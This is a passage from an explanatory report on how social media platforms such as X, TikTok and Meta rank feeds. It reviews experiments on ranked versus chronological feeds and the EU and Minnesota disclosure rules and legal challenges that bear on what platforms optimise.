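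Judging by their use of X, people who had chosen the chronological feed seemed to get more out of the ranked feed, although their choice of setting suggests they wanted to avoid it. They may have known that it would keep them on X for longer. Gauthier and colleagues cannot settle whether these people valued the ranked feed because they did not measure satisfaction with it. They asked about people's lives in general, and neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

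Asking people which feed they wanted to keep after trying both would have been more informative. Even then, choosing the ranked feed would show only that they preferred it to a chronological feed, not that they preferred it to one ranked by their own survey answers.

The experiment also showed that chronological feeds are a flawed comparison, because using a ranked feed can change what later appears in them. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative political activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, these people's chronological feeds had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The ranked feed had also shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not reverse this.

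A chronological feed does not show what people would have seen without a ranking system, because the system may have introduced them to many of the accounts in it. Some of the influence of Twitter's ranking would therefore be present in both timelines, so Milli and colleagues' comparison could understate how much the ranking had affected what people saw.

### Can ratings of posts tell us whether a feed is good?

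The pilot with feeds built from people's descriptions showed that people can approve of more of the posts in a feed without preferring it overall. They can also prefer a feed even though they approve of fewer of its posts. For example, a person might say no to more tweets about a war because each one is upsetting, but still want a feed that keeps them informed about it.

The wording of survey questions also matters, because a question about enjoyment and one about time well spent could favour different feeds. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the ones based on their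 ideals, and were more inclined to use that service again.

Rating posts one at a time probably doesn't explain why Twitter users disliked the ranked political tweets. The researchers asked the same question about both timelines, in random order, so any general reluctance to ask for upsetting tweets should have affected both. The ranking system could still have arranged its chosen tweets into a better feed, but the survey offers no evidence that it did.

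It is less clear how far the result applies to other people and platforms. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. All the studies in this section involved Americans, and most concerned X, where politics is unusually prominent. None tested TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, whose video feeds people may like or dislike for different reasons.

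X has also changed since the researchers collected their data. The Twitter survey and the feed-switching experiment date from 2023. The Stanford researchers collected their feeds in autumn 2024, nearly two years before they published their results, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ended in February 2025. None of these studies tested the transformer-based system that X published in January 2026, so the current For You feed may match what people want better or worse than earlier versions did.

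Finding out whether users value what engagement-based ranking selects would not cost much. Milli and colleagues paid $10 for each completed survey, or about $20,000 in total. The Stanford team has since shown that a browser extension can collect both of X's feeds.

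## What does the law require platforms to disclose?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain how they recommend content. It has applied since 2023 to the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, which also have several further duties. In the United States, Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires more specific disclosures about ranking, but the state agreed not to enforce it against several of the biggest companies while a court considers a challenge.

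Neither law plainly requires a company to publish the measure it uses to decide which ranking changes to release. The DSA's provisions differ in how close they come:

| Provision | What the largest platforms must do | Could it reveal the ranking objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Describe the main parameters of their recommendations | Only if they explain how they chose the weights |
| Article 38 | Offer a feed that does not use profiling | No |
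| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess the risks their systems create, and reduce them | Yes, and regulators can demand changes to it |
| Article 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Only as far as their other duties cover it |
| Article 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Yes, if the data include test results |

### Main parameters, and the reasons for them

Article 27 applies to most online platforms, but small companies are exempt unless the EU has designated their platform as one of the largest. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform's terms must explain in plain language the "main parameters" of its recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The terms must include at least the most significant criteria for suggesting content and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

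A parameter could be something the system learns from, something it predicts, or something its engineers try to increase. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a law firm's guide, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples, and notes that platforms need not describe every parameter. Most of these examples are inputs, and a company that lists its inputs accurately may still reveal very little about its objective.

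The requirement to give reasons could reach further. Here are two invented explanations of the same weight:

- "Viewing time is one of our most important signals because it helps us understand what interests you."
- "Viewing time has a large weight because, when we increased it, people opened the app more often."

Both explanations give a reason, but only the second reveals the objective. Verfassungsblog (2023) predicted that the value of Article 27 would depend on how people interpreted it, and platforms have mostly chosen the first kind of explanation. When the Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed their disclosures in March 2025, it found a lot about signals, less about predictions and nothing about the metrics companies use to judge their systems or teams. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how they weighted signals, and both said engagement counted most. Facebook's current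 page is more detailed and sorts predictions into three groups, but doesn't give the metrics.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to work out things such as someone's interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that this version is usually a chronological feed or one that is the same for large groups of people. Users often have trouble finding it, and few choose it.

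This gives users a way to avoid the platform's main ranking system without telling them what that system optimises. The alternative may even have the same objective. For example, a feed that showed everyone in Denmark the videos with the longest average viewing time would still reward viewing time without profiling anybody.

The institute also worries that people will try a poor alternative and then switch back. The company could then claim that users prefer engagement-based ranking, when they have only shown that they prefer it to that alternative.

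### Audits and researchers' access

An audit's findings depend on which legal duty it covers. If Article 27 requires only a list of the main inputs, a company with an accurate list could pass even if it launched every change that increased the time people spent on its platform. An audit of the company's risk assessment might examine more, because the auditor would have to ask whether the company had considered how its objective could harm people.

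Access to data could reveal more. A researcher who had a company's A/B test results and a record of the changes it released could see which measure predicted its decisions. If the data showed only which posts people saw, the researcher would face the same problems as those who study donated data. Verfassungsblog expected researchers' access to help people understand the risks of recommendations and give auditors material to use.

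Companies do not always cooperate as regulators think they should. In October 2025, for example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued preliminary findings about TikTok's treatment of researchers who wanted access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the impact of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them.

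### The Commission challenges viewing time

The Commission has got closest to ranking objectives through the duties to assess and reduce risks, not through the transparency rules. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings that concern how Meta and TikTok recommend content:

| Date | Platform | Alleged problem | Change to ranking the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design | Adapt the recommender system |
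| July 10 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Make recommendations less "engagement-oriented" |
| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Rely on explicit preferences instead of viewing time |

The first two cases both cover infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the personalised recommender system, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

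The November case focuses on ranking. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

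Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Each video may be harmless and only the repetition does damage, so removing individual videos would not solve this problem. The ranking system would have to account for what the person has already seen.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible, since investigators can show that a feed keeps repeating a topic without knowing the ranking formula. Establishing what TikTok is trying to maximise would be much harder with such tests, although the internal documents might help.

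EU officials would not describe their testing methods, in case platforms learned to game them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the test accounts behaved realistically, which can greatly affect an audit's results. TikTok, which has the right to examine and challenge the evidence, called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

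The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" eventually stops having an effect. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar result when they tested the "not interested" button.

Chan reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok could meet the second demand in its formula alone, by removing every prediction of viewing time while still choosing the remaining weights by their effect on daily minutes. It would then be in the same position as Plaza, the invented app that truthfully announced that its formula ignored time spent. To change the objective, the Commission would also have to examine how TikTok decides which changes to release.

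It would also have to define an explicit preference. Tapping "like" expresses something, but part of the Commission's complaint is that TikTok responds to likes with more of the same. Following stated preferences gives people more control, but it doesn't guarantee that the feed will be good for them, since someone with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for weight-loss videos.

### What could follow

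If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. It has already imposed one DSA fine of €120 million, on X in a separate case in December 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

Meta may face a similar case. The European Commission (2026) wrote in July that it was still investigating whether the recommender systems of Facebook and Instagram create rabbit holes that exploit children's inexperience. Country News' *EU demands Meta dismantle addictive design features* (2026) quotes Meta, responding to the July finding, as mentioning a daily screen-time cap of just 15 minutes. Like the two-hour limit in Meta's US settlement, a cap restricts how long someone sees the feed without changing what the feed optimises.

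In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. As described, the rule would be easy to satisfy, because a company could add a prediction of survey answers to its formula with a weight so small that it almost never changed the order of two videos.

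Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that meaningful change will require binding rules on design. The TikTok case shows that such rules would help companies as well as users, since TikTok has a general duty to reduce risks and must work out for itself how much weight its feed ranking may give to viewing time. But a binding rule would need to cover the weights given to different signals, or companies could comply without changing much.

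### Minnesota asks about weights and experiments

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act requires platforms to disclose information that the DSA does not explicitly mention. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must explain on its website how it assesses content quality and users' "expressed preferences". It must also explain how it uses these assessments in ranking, including how it weights them against other signals.

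Minnesota's law defines "expressed preferences" unusually strictly, requiring an indication that is freely given, considered, specific and unambiguous. Platforms may not infer these preferences from time spent, comments or reshares, because people also spend time on, comment on and reshare content they consider poor. Meta has cited reshares to investors as evidence of what people value, but that evidence would not satisfy this part of the law.

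Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must report each version's effect on how much people viewed and engaged with three kinds of content: posts that users rate as high or low quality, posts that do or don't fit users' expressed preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules.

This would have helped in judging Plaza's two hypothetical ranking changes, which raised time spent equally but had opposite effects on how many people called their visit worthwhile. If the worse change also led people to view more posts that they rated as low quality, Plaza would have to publish that, but not which change it released or why. Outsiders might still work out how Plaza chooses which changes to release by comparing hundreds of published results with the changes that later reached everyone.

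The law also requires platforms to disclose statistics on time spent and other activity for users at various percentiles, up to the 99.9th. These figures would show how much the heaviest users use an app, which an average hides, but they describe the outcome of ranking rather than its purpose.

These requirements have produced little information so far. Minnesota's law was due to take effect in July 2025. NetChoice (2025), a trade group that represents companies including Google, Meta and Snap, sued on June 30. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* reports that the state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until a judge ruled on the group's request to block it. The judge still had not ruled in late April 2026, when MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026) covered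 a second lawsuit, over a different Minnesota law.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* keeps the disclosure rules, with the clause on weighting unchanged, and from July 2027 also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

### The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute would have platforms publish four things:

- every source of data that a recommender system uses, including data from the company's other products;
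- the values in the ranking formula, sorted into four groups by weight;
- the metrics the company uses to measure long-term value to users, with how it calculates them, for whom and over what period;
- the metrics it uses to evaluate the teams that design the system.

The last item is the most important for identifying the objective. The institute points out that a platform may track thousands of metrics, so a full list would not show which ones take priority. A team usually has only a few targets, and its members' pay may depend on them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's later commentary, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, reports that these targets are often strongly tied to engagement.

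The four groups of weights are a compromise, because companies might claim the exact numbers as trade secrets and readers find them hard to interpret. But grouping them by size could make them even harder to interpret. This table uses X's published weights and the earlier invented example of a map of road closures. It ranks the seven terms first by the size of their weights and then by how much each changed the map's score:

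| Predicted action | Place by weight | Place by effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 7 |
| "Not interested" | 2 | 4 |
| Copied link | 3 | 2 |
| Reply | 4 | 5 |
| Repost | 5 | 6 |
| Like | 6 | 3 |
| Viewing time | 7 | 1 |

Viewing time would be in the lowest group by weight, although it affects this post's score more than any other term. To be useful, the groups would have to reflect each term's average contribution across the whole platform. Even then, they would hide gradual changes. Grouping by weight would not have shown X's repeated increases in its penalty for "not interested", because the penalty would have been in the top group throughout.

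Minnesota's *SF 4380*, a bill introduced in March 2026, follows the proposal closely. It would sort weights by their "relative importance in contributing to the system's output", which seems to mean their effect, and would require companies to publish their teams' objectives and performance metrics every year.

The bill would also regulate the objective itself. A system that uses personal data would have to maximise at least one measure of "long-term user value" by default. The measure would have to be based on what users say, or on predictions of their survey answers, so a company could not simply count return visits.

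But the company could choose the survey question. If it asked how likely people were to return for more posts like this one, as Bakhshi and colleagues did, it could argue that it was following users' stated preferences while in effect pursuing retention. Publishing the metric would at least let outsiders see this.

### Tests that last a year

The Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants platforms to keep a group of users on an older version of the ranking system for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them. It says a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms do not keep such a group for longer than a quarter.

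Suppose that after a year, 52% of users with the old ranking call their visits worthwhile, compared with 49% of everyone else. Each change released that year may have looked good in a two-week test, yet together the changes made the feed worse by this measure. This is a realistic possibility, since Facebook and YouTube have both seen results reverse over longer periods. The figures would not show which change was responsible.

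Long tests can also be dangerous if the new version is safer, because the control group stays on the old one. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10% of its users, who did not get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

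The Minnesota bill would let a state official exempt a change from the long test if it reduces direct and immediate harm and does not also increase engagement or revenue. The second condition is presumably meant to stop companies from describing ordinary product changes as safety measures. It seems too strict, because a change that protects teenagers and happens to increase use would still have to go through the test. An auditor could instead judge whether safety was the main reason for the change.

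### Is a ranking formula speech?

NetChoice mainly objects that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. NetChoice compares ranking to a newspaper's editorial decisions, and the state could not order a newspaper to explain how it chooses its front page.

Attorney General Keith Ellison defends the law as a response to secrecy. In the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*, he says companies have tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". His argument supports the clause on experiments better than the clause on quality, since newspapers do not normally test thousands of front pages on randomly chosen readers and measure their reactions.

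Courts have often sided with companies that challenge disclosure requirements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that California probably could not make platforms reveal their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of using the platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

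But those laws required companies to address controversial subjects. A disclosure that a like has a weight of 0.5, or that a team's target is more sessions, states a fact about the company's product. Minnesota's requirement that platforms explain how they judge "quality" is closer to the laws that courts have blocked, so it may be the part of the state's law most vulnerable to a challenge. The Knight-Georgetown Institute designed its own proposal with the First Amendment in mind but does not promise that it would survive a challenge.

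Companies have had less success against limits on feeds for children. In late 2024 a federal court let California restrict these feeds. It distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from parts that are merely functional, such as optimisation for time spent. The Ninth Circuit also refused to block the restrictions. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, it faulted NetChoice for not showing how each company's feed works and what it expresses. TikTok, Meta and YouTube then sought their own preliminary injunctions against the law, but Judge Edward Davila denied them in August 2026 (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

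To persuade a court that its ranking system is speech, a company may have to explain how the system works, which it wants to avoid. It also has a legal reason to describe its ranking as a judgement about what is valuable, because a court may give less protection to a system that just tries to keep people watching.

### Secrecy, gaming and usefulness

NetChoice also argues that the Minnesota law would take companies' trade secrets without compensation. The value of these secrets probably varies a lot. X has published its weights and continues to revise them. A rival that copied TikTok's weights would still lack TikTok's trained models and its data on how users behave.

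Team targets can be more sensitive because they may reveal an unannounced product. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that regulators could allow exceptions in such cases while keeping publication as the default.

Spammers could use exact weights to design posts that score highly, but they would learn much less from broad groups of weights and almost nothing from a team's targets. A company might also evade the rules by giving its teams one set of targets and publishing another. Outsiders would have no way to tell, so the institute recommends that independent auditors check the targets.

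If the law covered only the metrics a company uses to "evaluate" its teams, even an honest company could leave out something important. At the Los Angeles trial, for example, Mark Zuckerberg called Instagram's projections for daily use milestones, not goals, and such milestones might not count. A safer law would also require companies to publish the measures they used to decide on each major ranking change.

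The cost of complying is a stronger objection to Minnesota's current law than to the newer bill. NetChoice complains that the law requires data from far beyond the state, and the wording supports this, since it covers "all platform account holders" and doesn't limit the experiments to those involving Minnesotans. The bill defines a user as someone in Minnesota, but it would let each user claim at least $5,000 for a violation, so an error that affected a million people could cost a company $5 billion. Companies would therefore have good reason to contest every vague term.

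A description of thousands of experiments would be far too long and technical for most users, though researchers and journalists could search it for patterns. Team targets are much easier to understand. If a company had to publish that its feed team's main target this year was to increase daily visits by 2%, users with no technical knowledge could compare that target with the company's claim that it ranks posts by their value.
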